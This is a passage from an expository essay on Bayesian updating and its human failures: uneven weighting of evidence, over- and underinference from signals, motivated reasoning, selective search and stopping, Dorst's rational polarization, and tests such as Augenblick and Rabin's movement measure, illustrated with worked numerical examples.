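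Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found some further support in an experiment on financial advice. Almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

### Giving contrary evidence less weight

Ruth may also read every piece of evidence correctly and still weigh it unevenly. It helps to write Bayes' rule in logarithms, which turn its multiplication into addition. In 1980 the economist David Grether added a weight, w, to the evidence:

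log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio

A weight of 1 gives Bayes' rule. A person with a smaller weight underreacts to the evidence, and one with a larger weight overreacts. Because w multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a weight of one half replaces the ratio with its square root, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only 3.

Suppose ten examiners hear Leo play, and each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3 in one direction or the other. Five think he is talented and five think he isn't. The verdicts cancel out, and anyone who started at 50% should still be there. But Ruth gives the unfavourable verdicts half weight. Each favourable one multiplies her odds by 3, and each unfavourable one divides them by only 1.73. After all ten her odds are

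3⁵ ÷ 3^2.5 = 3^2.5 ≈ 15.6

which is a probability of 94%. A rival teacher who gave the favourable verdicts half weight would end at 6%.

Ruth updated in the right direction every time. She became less confident after each unfavourable verdict, so she can truthfully say that she took the critics into account. More evidence of the same kind makes her overconfidence worse, and with ten verdicts on each side she would reach 99.6%.

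Her weights violate conservation of expected evidence. At 50%, she should consider a favourable verdict as likely as an unfavourable one. The first would raise her credence to 75% and the second would lower it to 37%, for an average of 56% instead of 50%. The error is easy to miss because, unlike Ana, she does lower her credence after unfavourable evidence, but not by enough.

Sometimes the lower weight is correct. If the unfavourable examiners heard Leo for two minutes and the others for an hour, the unfavourable verdicts may have had a likelihood ratio of only 1.73, and 94% would be right. But then Ruth should have given those examiners the same low weight if they had praised him.

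### Errors of weight without a motive

People also misjudge the strength of evidence when they don't care what it shows. In experiments in the 1960s, participants who drew coloured chips from bags revised their beliefs too little, which psychologists call conservatism. Conservatism can't explain Ruth's 94%, because the ten verdicts would still cancel out if she gave them all half weight.

People do not always react too little to evidence. According to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024), the finding of conservatism came from experiments that used fairly strong evidence. In one survey of about 500 experimental conditions, whenever participants saw a single signal of the standard kind, it was right at least 60% of the time.

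They therefore tested weaker signals too. A computer picked one of two decks, which were equally likely, and showed participants a card from it. One deck had more diamonds and the other had correspondingly more spades. The researchers varied the share of the commoner suit from just over 50% to about 95%, giving 16 strengths of evidence, and asked 500 people how likely each deck was. A formula with two estimated numbers fitted the average answers well:

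perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here means the size of the log likelihood ratio. By this formula, people who should be 90% confident after seeing a card reach only 83%, while people who should be 52.5% confident reach about 54%. The error switches from overreaction to underreaction at signals that are right 64% of the time. Participants treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were.

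Augenblick and colleagues think people can easily tell which conclusion evidence supports but have only a rough idea of its strength. Their estimates of strength therefore shrink towards a middling value, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. As this explanation predicts, participants whose answers varied more made larger errors in both directions. The errors also affected what participants would pay for evidence. When they could buy cards as clues before guessing, most bought at least one that was too weak to be worth its price, and 81% bought too few of the strongest.

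The pattern held in a second experiment with unequal priors, and in a third with 500 basketball fans, who estimated a team's chances as a hypothetical game unfolded. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, which are much stronger evidence. Prices in sports betting and stock options show a similar pattern. But the theory applies only when people notice the evidence and know which outcome it favors, and they often miss very weak evidence.

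This error can look like bias towards one side when one side's evidence comes in smaller pieces than the other's. Suppose 24 small hints each multiply the odds that Leo is talented by 1.1, and one rigorous test divides them by 10. Together they almost cancel out. If Ruth took each item separately and followed the formula above, she would exaggerate the hints, underrate the test and end up 87% sure that Leo is talented, even if she didn't care whether he was. If the hints had been unfavourable and the test favourable, the same error would have taken her far below 50%.

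### Whether a belief or a goal sets the weight

If Ruth does weigh evidence by the side it supports, she may be favouring what she believes or what she wants. The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls it confirmation bias when a person's prior determines the likelihood ratio, and motivated reasoning when a goal other than accuracy determines it, such as agreeing with one's political group. The two are easy to confuse because a goal that affects how people weigh new evidence has usually affected their earlier beliefs too. The prior and the likelihood ratio then support the same conclusion, although neither determines the other.

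In the example of the ten examiners, favouring what you want to be true can lead to a different result from favouring what you already believe. Suppose Ruth starts at 50% and the verdicts alternate, starting with an unfavourable one. If she wants Leo to be talented, she gives every unfavourable verdict half weight and ends at 94%, whatever their order. If she only favours what she already believes, she gives the first verdict full weight, because she doesn't lean either way yet, and drops to 25%. From then on she gives the favourable verdicts half weight, because they contradict her belief, and ends at 6%.

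Kahan similarly predicts that political groups may interpret the same information differently even on a new issue, where people have no prior belief to confirm. His example is the risks of nanotechnology when few people had heard of it. This test doesn't fully rule out confirmation bias, because people who know nothing about nanotechnology may have firm beliefs about industry or regulators that bear on its risks.

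Kahan also holds that people whose priors only partly determine how they weigh evidence will still approach the truth, just more slowly. Rabin and Schrag's threshold shows that this is too optimistic, and so does the example of uneven weighting. In ten typical lessons, Leo has six poor ones and four good ones. At half weight, the six poor lessons count as only three, so a false belief in his talent would tend to grow.

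An article from the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, argues that motivated reasoning can be rational for the individual. One person's votes and purchases are too small to affect the climate, so being wrong about it does that person no harm, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues they depend on can harm them a great deal. This argument works only where somebody else bears the consequences of the mistake, so it doesn't apply to Helen, who would have to pay for the damp herself.

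### Adding the cost of error

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) presents a computational model in which the consequences of holding a belief affect whether a person accepts it. In the first stage, the mind unconsciously uses ordinary Bayesian inference to give each hypothesis a posterior probability. In the second stage, also unconscious, it works out the expected value of accepting each hypothesis, allowing for the chance that the hypothesis is false. The person consciously believes whichever hypothesis has the higher expected value. Pascal argued for believing in God on similar grounds, but Rigoli proposes that people form ordinary beliefs this way without knowing it.

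In one of Rigoli's examples, a person's posterior probability that climate change is real is only 20%. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting the opposite view has an expected value of 2, the person will believe in climate change. Confidence in the belief is the difference between the two expected values, here 1.6.

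The model can also produce confirmation bias if it includes a bonus for keeping one's previous view. Suppose being right is worth 5 and being wrong is worth 2, whichever view a person holds. Without a bonus, she changes her mind when the probability of her old view falls below 50%. With a bonus of 1, she keeps it until the probability falls below 33%. If being right were worth 20, the same bonus would make her keep it only until the probability fell below 47%, so a strong enough wish to be accurate nearly removes the bias.

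Wanting something to be true has no effect by itself in this model. If Ruth would be delighted to have a talented pupil, she gets that benefit from Leo's talent whether or not she believes in it, so it adds the same amount to both options. A model in which wishes raise the prior would instead predict that people are generally optimistic. Rigoli argues that the evidence for general optimism is mixed, while the smaller body of evidence that the consequences of mistakes affect probability judgments is more consistent.

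The main example is a 2009 experiment in which participants estimated the chance that a child would pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could put up a fence after hearing their judgment than when he could do nothing. This result fits the model, because underestimating the danger matters only if somebody could have prevented the harm. But participants may have reported a higher number than they believed to make the father act.

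Rigoli offers the model as theory and presents no new data. To support it, Rigoli argues that models that leave out motives can't explain why people sometimes become surer of a view after hearing a message against it, but Jern and colleagues proved that Bayesian reasoners with suitable background beliefs can respond this way.

Rigoli's model also differs from Rabin and Schrag's in when the distortion happens. In Rigoli's model the unconscious posterior remains accurate, so a new reward for being right could change a person's belief even after all the evidence was in. In Rabin and Schrag's model the person has misread the evidence itself, which is harder to undo. The accountability experiments that Kunda reviewed fit Rabin and Schrag's model better, because asking people to justify their judgments after they had seen the evidence didn't help. But most of those experiments concerned first impressions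 of people in whom participants had no stake, so they don't show at what point a strong wish distorts belief.

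## Selective searching and stopping, and whether predictable belief change can be rational

Ruth misread evidence she already had, or weighed it unevenly. People can also affect which evidence they get by choosing whom to ask, what to read and when to stop looking.

Nadia has paid a deposit to a private school and hopes it is good, but she is only 50% sure. At the open day, the head teacher tells her five independent facts about the school, each true of 60% of good schools and 30% of bad ones. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 2, so if she takes all five at face value, her odds rise to 32 to 1 and her credence to 97%. But the head teacher chose which facts to mention. If he would have found five such facts whether or not the school was good, hearing them has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should stay at 50%.

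What selected facts are worth depends on how many the teller had to choose from. Suppose the head teacher mentions five favourable facts whenever he can find that many:

| Facts he could check | Chance of finding five if the school is good | Chance of finding five if it is bad | Nadia's credence after hearing five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.24% | 97% |
| 10 | 83% | 15% | 85% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 76% | 57% |
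| 40 | nearly 100% | 99.7% | 50% |

All five facts may be true and easy to check. But Nadia should ask how likely it was that somebody who wanted to impress her could find five such facts, not how likely the facts themselves were. If he had twenty facts to choose from and could find only four favourable ones, she should be almost certain that the school is bad, even though everything he told her was favourable.

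### Biasing one's own search

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people can filter their own evidence. Someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow (2018), in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this can't work for anyone who keeps in mind what they are doing.

Salow measures an inquiry's bias by the expected change in how well a person's evidence supports a claim. The inquiry is biased towards the claim if the average change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is positive. An inquiry that is certain to settle the matter is unbiased. Someone who starts at 30% has a 30% chance of rising by 70 points and a 70% chance of falling by 30, so the expected change is zero. The most obviously biased inquiries are no-lose investigations, which might produce evidence for the claim but are guaranteed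 not to produce evidence against it.

Salow argues that reading only one side need not tilt the odds in its favour, and compares it to hearing the prosecution's case in a trial. Jurors know that the prosecution will present only incriminating facts, so if its case is about as strong as they expected, they should keep an open mind until they have heard the defence. Similarly, someone who picks up a creationist book expects to find facts that are hard to explain by evolution, and should already have allowed for them. The book is evidence against evolution only if its facts are more impressive than the reader expected, and it is evidence for evolution if they are less impressive.

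Nadia can try the same thing by ringing the parent she thinks most likely to praise the school. Suppose this parent has a 95% chance of being enthusiastic if the school is good and an 85% chance if it is bad. Enthusiasm would raise her credence only from 50% to 53%, while a lukewarm answer would lower it to 25%. She is 90% likely to hear enthusiasm, but her expected posterior is still 50%. Asking a well-informed friend to call only if the school is good wouldn't help either, because she would learn just as much from the friend's silence.

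Salow's argument covers only people who respond correctly to all their evidence, and it sets aside several other ways of influencing one's future beliefs:

- Exploiting a known irrationality. You could print the case for a claim in a clean, bold font and the case against it in Comic Sans, expecting the first to seem more convincing.
- Changing one's standards for judging evidence for no good reason, if people can do that.
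- Forgetting. You could ask a friend to tell you in a year's time that you are popular, and by then forget that you asked.
- Doing something that is itself evidence. Someone who takes up smoking gains evidence that they will develop lung cancer, but there is nothing odd about how they inquired.

Forgetting and known irrationality are common. Salow remarks that nudging people to compliment us would be pointless if we weren't so good at forgetting how hard we had tried. Salow also accepts that people generally give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, so one-sided reading may well produce the belief they want.

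Suppose Nadia forgets why she chose that parent and treats her as a typical one, who would be enthusiastic with probability 0.8 if the school is good and 0.4 if it is bad. Enthusiasm now raises Nadia's credence to 67%, and a lukewarm answer still lowers it to 25%. Since she is still 90% likely to hear enthusiasm, her credence will rise to 62.5% on average. Forgetting how she chose the parent is enough to make her inquiry biased.

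### Stopping when satisfied

Nadia could also choose parents at random but stop asking as soon as she is 90% sure that the school is good. This looks like cheating, and it does improve her chances of reaching 90%, though not by much. By conservation of expected evidence, her final credences must average 50%, so

chance of reaching 90% × 0.9 ≤ 0.5

and she can succeed at most 5 times in 9, or 56% of the time. If she had instead arranged a single conclusive inspection, she would have ended up certain that the school was good half of the time.

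When she reaches 90%, there is still a one in ten chance that the school is bad. Cases where she reaches 90% and the school is bad make up at most 1/18 of all cases. The school is bad in half of all cases, so if it is bad, she has at most a one in nine chance of reaching 90%. This is an average over all the ways the school could be bad. If the school is only just short of good, a patient enough search might be almost certain to reach 90%. But she must have thought such near misses unlikely from the start, or the parents' answers couldn't have made her so confident.

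Stopping early doesn't make her 90% confidence too high if she has used Bayes' rule correctly and counted every answer, but she loses the chance to find out that she was wrong. Salow accepts that a search like this can be motivated without being biased.

Salow's own example is a coin that is either fair or biased towards heads. You keep tossing until you have seen more heads than tails, which is sure to happen eventually. Such a narrow majority of heads can be evidence that the coin is fair. If the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the results that favour bias are more common but weak. Stopping after a single head, for example, favours bias by 1.2 to 1. Stopping with six heads and five tails very slightly favours fairness, and stopping with 50 heads and 49 tails favours it by about 6 to 1.

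Ordinary significance tests don't have this protection. A researcher who tests after every new observation and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level will eventually get one, even if there is no effect.

In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked when a Bayesian could design an experiment certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis, which they called reasoning to a foregone conclusion. They showed that this is impossible under the usual axioms of probability, whatever the stopping rule. It becomes possible if probabilities are only finitely additive, meaning that they must add up over finitely many mutually exclusive possibilities but need not over infinitely many.

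Suppose someone picks a whole number by one of two methods, which you think equally likely. The first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, 2 a probability of 1/4, 3 a probability of 1/8, and so on. The second is a lottery that gives every whole number the same chance, which must be zero. Any number you see had some chance under the first method and none under the second, so you are certain to go from 50% to 100% confidence in the first. Someone with such credences might pay not to see the number. Nadia's questions have finitely many answers, so this can't happen to her.

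### Beliefs that people can see coming

People can often predict how their beliefs will change. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) gives the example of searching online for an unexplained symptom, which you can expect to make you more worried. Another example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most Oxford students accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most Harvard students rejected. Once Cohen had chosen Oxford, he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction, even though his choice was no evidence for it.

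Whether a predictable change in belief can be rational depends on whether the person could have predicted it themselves. Jern and colleagues' Bayesians moved apart after seeing the same studies, but they didn't know beforehand what the studies would find, and other findings would have moved them the other way. An observer who knew the findings could have predicted the change, but the Bayesians themselves couldn't.

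Dorst's essay *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* makes the case with an example about two political opinions. Nathan is 50% sure that abortion is wrong and 50% sure that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he is 50% sure that they are either both true or both false. He is about to become interested in politics, and knows that most people who do end up accepting both claims or rejecting both. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% sure that both are true, and a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% sure that both are false. His later credence that they are either both true or both false will then average at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

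A natural reply is that Nathan should already see an indirect connection, since if Republicans are right about abortion, they may be right about guns too. Dorst answers with a more general argument, which rests on an identity that holds for any standard Bayesian. Covariance measures how far two things tend to go together, and

covariance of the claims now = expected covariance of the claims later + covariance of his later opinions about them

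Nathan expects his later opinions to be positively correlated, so the last term is positive. Conservation of expected evidence would therefore require him to expect to see a weaker connection between the claims later than he sees now. Dorst finds that bizarre, since people who follow politics usually come to see more connections between issues.

The argument shows that someone like Nathan isn't a standard Bayesian, but it doesn't show whether he is irrational. The figures are also hypothetical, and actual differences between groups may partly reflect who joins them. For example, liberal colleges may make students liberal, but liberal students may also be more likely to choose those colleges.

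### Ambiguous evidence

Dorst thinks that some predictable changes in belief are rational, because people can be rightly unsure how to respond to their evidence. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when a person can't tell which credence it justifies, whereas Fryer and colleagues used the word for signals that could support either side.

The theory needs a standard of rationality that doesn't assume conservation of expected evidence. Dorst's standard is that the person values the update, meaning that for any decision she might face, she would be at least as happy to leave it to her updated opinions as to make it now. Such updates also never lower her expected accuracy. Dorst proves that if people are always certain which credences are rational for them, the updates they value are exactly those that obey conservation of expected evidence, but that if they can be uncertain about this, they can value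 an update that violates it.

The main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P?A?ET can be completed to make an English word (here, "planet"). She gets a string with a solution if a coin lands heads and one without if it lands tails, so she starts out 50% sure that there is a solution.

A standard Bayesian treats failing to find a word as evidence like any other. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that a word exists, and she finds 60% of the words that do. She will find one 30% of the time, which raises her confidence to 100%. The other 70% of the time, her confidence should fall to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. Her average posterior is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.286 = 0.5, which equals her prior.

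In Dorst's version, Haley finds half of the words that exist, so a standard Bayesian would fall to 33% after a failed search. But Dorst thinks that she can also respond to subtle hints that a string looks like a word, without being sure whether she has noticed any. The rational credence after a failed search is then 67% if there is a word and 33% if there isn't. Since she can't tell which case she is in, she can't be sure which credence is rational. The average is

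½ × 0.33 + ¼ × 0.67 + ¼ × 1 = 0.58

so she can expect her credence to rise by 8 points. Yet these credences are at least as accurate as the standard Bayesian's in every case, and more accurate when she misses a word. They rise on average because success is easier to interpret than failure.

Dorst tested this with two groups. "Headsers", like Haley, got a solvable string if a coin landed heads, and "Tailsers" got one if it landed tails. Each participant saw four strings, each with its own coin toss. Afterwards, Headsers' average credence in heads was 57.7% and Tailsers' was 36.3%.

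People's beliefs might also diverge because they react too little to weak evidence, and failing to find a word is weaker evidence than finding one. To test this, Dorst gave other participants draws from urns. One urn held a black marble and a red one, and the other held two red ones. A black marble was therefore conclusive and a red one was weak evidence, but it was clear how to respond to either. These participants' beliefs diverged too, but significantly less. The gap between Headsers and Tailsers was somewhere between 7 and 23 points larger with words than with marbles.

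The experiment shows that the researcher could predict how participants' beliefs would change. Dorst accepts that it doesn't show participants could predict this themselves. It also doesn't establish that the change was rational, because people may underrate their skill at finding words. Someone who finds 60% of them but thinks she finds only 30% will fall to 41% after a failed search, when she should fall to 29%. Her average credence will then be 59%, close to what the Headsers reported. The marbles don't rule this out, because people don't have to estimate their own skill to interpret a marble.

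### From small shifts to strong beliefs

Dorst wants to explain why people can confidently predict large changes in their political beliefs, and an expected rise from 50% to 58% is much smaller than that. You can't confidently predict a large change if you value your later opinions in the full sense. If you are at 50% now, you can value your final opinion in that sense only if your chance of ending at 90% or more is at most 5 in 9, the same limit that applied to Nadia's stopping rule.

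Dorst avoids this problem by using a long series of puzzles and a weaker standard. Haley now cares only about how the coins landed and whether she found each word, and she forgets the letters after each puzzle. She expects each step to leave her at least as accurate about the coins as she was before. But her average credence in heads drifts towards 58%, and after enough puzzles she becomes almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. She could have predicted this change at the start, when she was only about 50% sure that more than half had landed heads.

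The main version of this result therefore relies on forgetting, which Salow had set aside. Dorst replies that it isn't irrational to forget details that don't matter to you. But the forgotten letters were Haley's only way to recheck her failed searches, so they mattered to the question she cared about.

Dorst applies the theory to how people treat studies they disagree with. Looking for a flaw in a study is like looking for a word, because a flaw you find is easy to interpret, while failing to find one leaves you unsure what to think. People are also better at finding flaws in arguments against their own side, so they can expect to learn more from examining those. In Dorst's simulations, agents always examined the study they expected to make their beliefs most accurate, and the beliefs of two groups with different skills steadily diverged.

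A single search has little effect. In one of Dorst's examples, someone who is 25% sure that guns increase safety examines a study that supports the claim and can expect to end up 24.2% sure. It would take many such searches to produce a strong conviction.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued earlier that examining unwelcome studies more closely can be reasonable, but that people who know they are doing it should correct for it. If you search one study harder for flaws, you should be less surprised to find one, and finding none should count in the study's favour. Dorst agrees when the evidence is clear, but thinks that ambiguity prevents people from making the full correction.

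### Objections to Dorst

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an online forum post, defends the standard view. Haley has credences about whether there is a word and whether she will find it. If she also notices hints, she can have credences about those too, including how often she would notice them when there was no word. Once she has a prior over every combination of observation and truth, Bayes' rule gives a definite credence after each observation, and her average credence can't drift. When she hears the answer and thinks "I should have seen that", she may only be wishing she were better at word puzzles. The post accepts that real people's credences will drift, because nobody can keep track of so many, but considers this a failure of rationality.

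Dorst replies that this kind of objection assumes people can always tell what they have observed. Haley may respond to a hint without knowing that she noticed it, so she can't work out what she should believe given that observation. The disagreement is therefore partly about what rationality can require. If it requires people to respond perfectly to whatever they can identify with certainty, Haley's confidence should be 33% after every failed search. But that would make her less accurate than someone who lets vague hints influence them.

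A commenter on the post adds a betting argument. If Haley's average credence in heads will rise, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from her now that pays $1 on heads, and also agree with her now on a price, based on her expected credence, for a later bet on tails. The bookmaker would then profit however the coin landed. Another commenter replies that Haley could refuse to agree on the later price in advance.

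She could, but she would still be easy to exploit on average. Suppose the bookmaker buys the heads ticket for 50 cents and sells it back after the search at whatever her credence then is. With Dorst's numbers, the bookmaker loses 17 cents half of the time, gains 17 cents a quarter of the time and 50 cents a quarter of the time, for an average profit of about 8 cents. The bookmaker could lose money in any single round but would almost certainly profit over hundreds of them. Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit Haley doesn't cover this scheme, because it concerns bets whose terms don't depend on her later credence. Real bookmakers would struggle to do this to anyone, but the example shows that even a drift that Dorst considers rational can lose her money on average.

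### Evidence that a person can't recognise

The dispute is part of an older one about what counts as evidence. According to evidence externalism, a person's evidence can include facts about the outside world as well as how things seem to them. If you see a red wall in good light, your evidence includes the fact that it is red. If the wall is actually white but lit by a red lamp, your evidence is only that it looks red, and you can't tell that you are missing anything. Many philosophers find this view attractive because it helps to explain how we can know about the world.

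Salow shows that it would also permit an investigation that could raise your confidence but never lower it. You could ask a friend who knows whether you are popular to show you a red wall if you are, and a white wall under a red lamp if you aren't. You would get conclusive evidence if you are popular and no evidence either way if you aren't. If you started out 50% confident that you were popular, you would end at 100% or stay at 50%, an average of 75%.

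Salow considers this absurd and concludes that people's evidence must always show them what evidence they do and don't have. Under some idealising assumptions, Salow proves that an open-eyed inquiry can be biased only if this principle fails. Salow concedes that it is hard to accept the principle without becoming sceptical about the outside world. Dorst uses much the same mathematics to reach the opposite conclusion. Dorst sees no reason to call an update irrational if it leads you to the truth in one case and leaves your beliefs unchanged in the other, since such an update can only help.

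In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das gives an example in which the evidence does harm. You are 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red lamp, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood sprayed with perfume. You know that nobody has used both tricks. You then look at the wall and smell it.

Your credence that the wall is genuine goes up whatever the truth is. If the wall is genuine, you learn that it is red and made of sandalwood, and your credence rises to 100%. If the colour is fake, you still learn by smell that the wall is sandalwood. That rules out ordinary wood and raises your credence to 0.99/0.995, or 99.5%. If the scent is fake, you still learn by sight that the wall is not white, and your credence again rises to 99.5%.

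Suppose you must choose between $992.50 in cash and a ticket that pays $1,000 if the wall is genuine. Before you look, the ticket is worth $990 to you, so you should take the cash. After you look, it will be worth at least $995 to you, so you will take the ticket. Since you can foresee this, you should choose before you look, even though looking is free.

Das derives this from evidence externalism and conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule for updating on evidence. Das argues against a third idea, that it is always rational to gather and use free evidence. Given some plausible assumptions, the three can't all be true, and Das argues that giving up either of the first two would have serious drawbacks. Salow's argument favours giving up externalism. Dorst would deny that the update is rational, because someone who is 99% confident wouldn't want to leave the choice to her later self.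 In earlier work, Dorst proposed a condition on evidence that rules out such cases. Das considers the condition arbitrary for an externalist, because a trick lamp shouldn't stop you from learning things by smell.

### When predictability is a sign of bias

None of these arguments justifies Ana in taking both a reply and silence as signs that her friend was avoiding her, because she knew which of the two she had received. Salow's and Dorst's results both imply that people who can tell what they have learned shouldn't expect their credence to move in a particular direction. The same applies to Nadia if she is waiting for an inspection grade, and to Marta with her accounts.

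The dispute matters when the evidence is an impression or comes from searching one's own thoughts, such as for a flaw in an argument. If Dorst is right, a small predictable drift in belief may then be the best a person can do; if the critics are right, it may be a sign of ordinary human limits. Neither explanation requires a motive to reach a particular conclusion, which complicates the statistical tests that rely on conservation of expected evidence.

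Even on Dorst's account, a person who notices such a drift has reason to counteract it. Dorst accepts that if you were choosing a policy for your whole life, you would expect to be more accurate by examining both sides equally. Selective scrutiny looks best only when you choose one study at a time. If Nadia can predict that a month of looking for flaws in other parents' complaints will make her sure of the school, she should decide now to look just as hard for flaws in their praise.

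## What a record of someone's beliefs can reveal

Clara's builder has promised to finish her kitchen by Christmas. Every Sunday she writes down how likely she thinks he is to meet that deadline. Her entries so far are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. She doesn't record what she saw or heard each week. A friend who suspects her of wishful thinking finds the list and wonders whether she has been following the evidence.

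The friend can't check any single update without knowing the evidence and its likelihoods, but can test whether the numbers change the way a Bayesian's would.

### Almost any record fits some model

Suppose the friend has data on a hundred of the builder's clients, who each start out 50% sure that their own kitchen will be ready on time. The builder then sends each client a progress report, after which half of them are 80% sure and the other half are 100% sure. Nobody has become less confident, and the average has risen from 50% to 90%. This looks like a clear violation of conservation of expected evidence.

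Yet every client may have used Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose they all expected one of three kinds of report:

| Report | Chance if the kitchen will be on time | Chance if it will be late | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Good | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

The clients thought there was a 50% chance of a bad report and a 25% chance of each of the other two, so they expected an average posterior of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. Their arithmetic was right, but they were wrong about this builder, who never sends bad reports.

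Molavi (2021) proves in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* that an explanation of this kind is almost always available. He imagines an analyst with ideal data, who sees exact credences before and after the evidence for as many people as needed, all with the same prior and the same way of updating. If there are finitely many possibilities and people initially give each a nonzero credence, every pattern of posteriors fits Bayes' rule under some beliefs about how the evidence arises. The analyst can rule out Bayesian updating only if someone comes to believe something they had given a probability of zero.

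In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) describes the condition as the prior containing a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of that average and something else. The clients' prior of 50% is an equal mixture of the 90% they reached on average and the 10% they would have reached after a bad report. The condition rules out more when the possibilities have no upper limit, as with a sum of money, because a Bayesian's posteriors then can't give extreme values far more weight than the prior did. But Molavi concludes that testing whether people follow Bayes' rule may not be feasible in many settings.

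Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about laboratory work. If nothing limits what participants might believe about the experiment, "anything goes", including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. Bayes' rule becomes testable when the design restricts those beliefs, for instance by generating the information during the experiment. Molavi compares the assumptions that different researchers have made, and they can be put in order of strength:

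| What the observer assumes about people's expectations | What their credences must then satisfy |
|---|---|
| They gave some chance to every kind of report they received | Nobody comes to believe what they had given zero probability |
| They also expected only the kinds of report that do arrive | The prior lies between the lowest and the highest posterior |
| They also knew how often each kind arrives | The average posterior equals the prior |

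The builder's clients meet the first requirement but fail the second. The second requirement is still weak. If half of the clients had ended at 45% and half at 95%, they would have met it even though their average was 70%, because they could have been Bayesians who expected the good news only 10% of the time.

The tests in the rest of this section rely on the last row. When someone fails one of them, either they departed from Bayes' rule or they were wrong about what evidence to expect. Noor and Yang argue that anyone who defends a person's updating by appealing to mistaken expectations should have to plausibly explain why the person held them.

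It would also help to ask people in advance how they expect their beliefs to change. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser have studied what researchers can learn when they have this information too. A client at 50% who says she will end at either 80% or 100% has contradicted herself, whatever the builder's habits are. One who says there is an even chance that she will end at 10% may be consistent and merely wrong about the builder. Ana's friends could have settled her case by asking her, before the day was over, how she would interpret a reply.

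### A wish that affects only the prior

Clara's neighbour Sofia has hired the same builder, and both women are 80% sure that he will finish on time. Sofia started at 50% and then saw him finish other kitchens on time, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Clara has seen no such evidence, but she has invited her whole family for Christmas, and her wish to have a kitchen by then has multiplied her odds by 4.

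In logarithms, the odds after any amount of further evidence are

log odds = log starting odds + log 4 + sum of the later log likelihood ratios

for both of them. The log 4 comes from evidence in Sofia's case and from a wish in Clara's, but it is the same number. If they read the later evidence in the same way, their credences will agree after every report, however many reports there are.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, credit this equivalence to another 2025 paper by Little. They conclude that a motive that affects only the prior is nearly impossible to detect with any experimental design, because it produces the same updating as honest prior information, whatever evidence follows. They also consider this kind of motivated reasoning less harmful in the long run, since enough shared evidence should bring the beliefs of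 people with different wishes closer together.

Clara's and Sofia's records match only if Clara's wish acts once. Suppose the builder sends a report that is equally likely whether or not he will finish on time. Sofia stays at 80%, but Clara rises to 94% if her wish multiplies her odds by 4 again as she reads it. Their records then differ, so a record of credences can show that something is distorting how a person reads evidence. To find out whether a wish is hidden in the prior, the friend would need other information, such as what Clara knew when she began. Researchers can also create the wish themselves and see whether the prior changes.

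### Movement and uncertainty reduction

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a test that needs only the credences. The test compares how much people change their minds with how much certainty they gain.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Going from 50% to 70% and back to 50% gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence. It peaks at 0.25 when the credence is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, so it is zero in this example.

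For a Bayesian who knows what kinds of evidence to expect, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. The reason is an identity that holds for any single change, from p to q:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left-hand side is movement minus uncertainty reduction. Before the evidence arrives, p is known and the expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages to zero. Adding up the steps extends the result to a record of any length. If the person eventually learns the answer, the final uncertainty is zero, so the total movement must on average equal the initial uncertainty.

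Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coin tosses and considers how likely it is that both will land heads:

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. Someone who overreacted to a first head by moving to 75% would have an average movement of 5/16, two thirds more than a Bayesian's.

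The size of each change in credence has to be squared before it is added to the total, because otherwise a Bayesian whose credence moved back and forth in tiny steps could accumulate almost any amount of movement before learning the answer.

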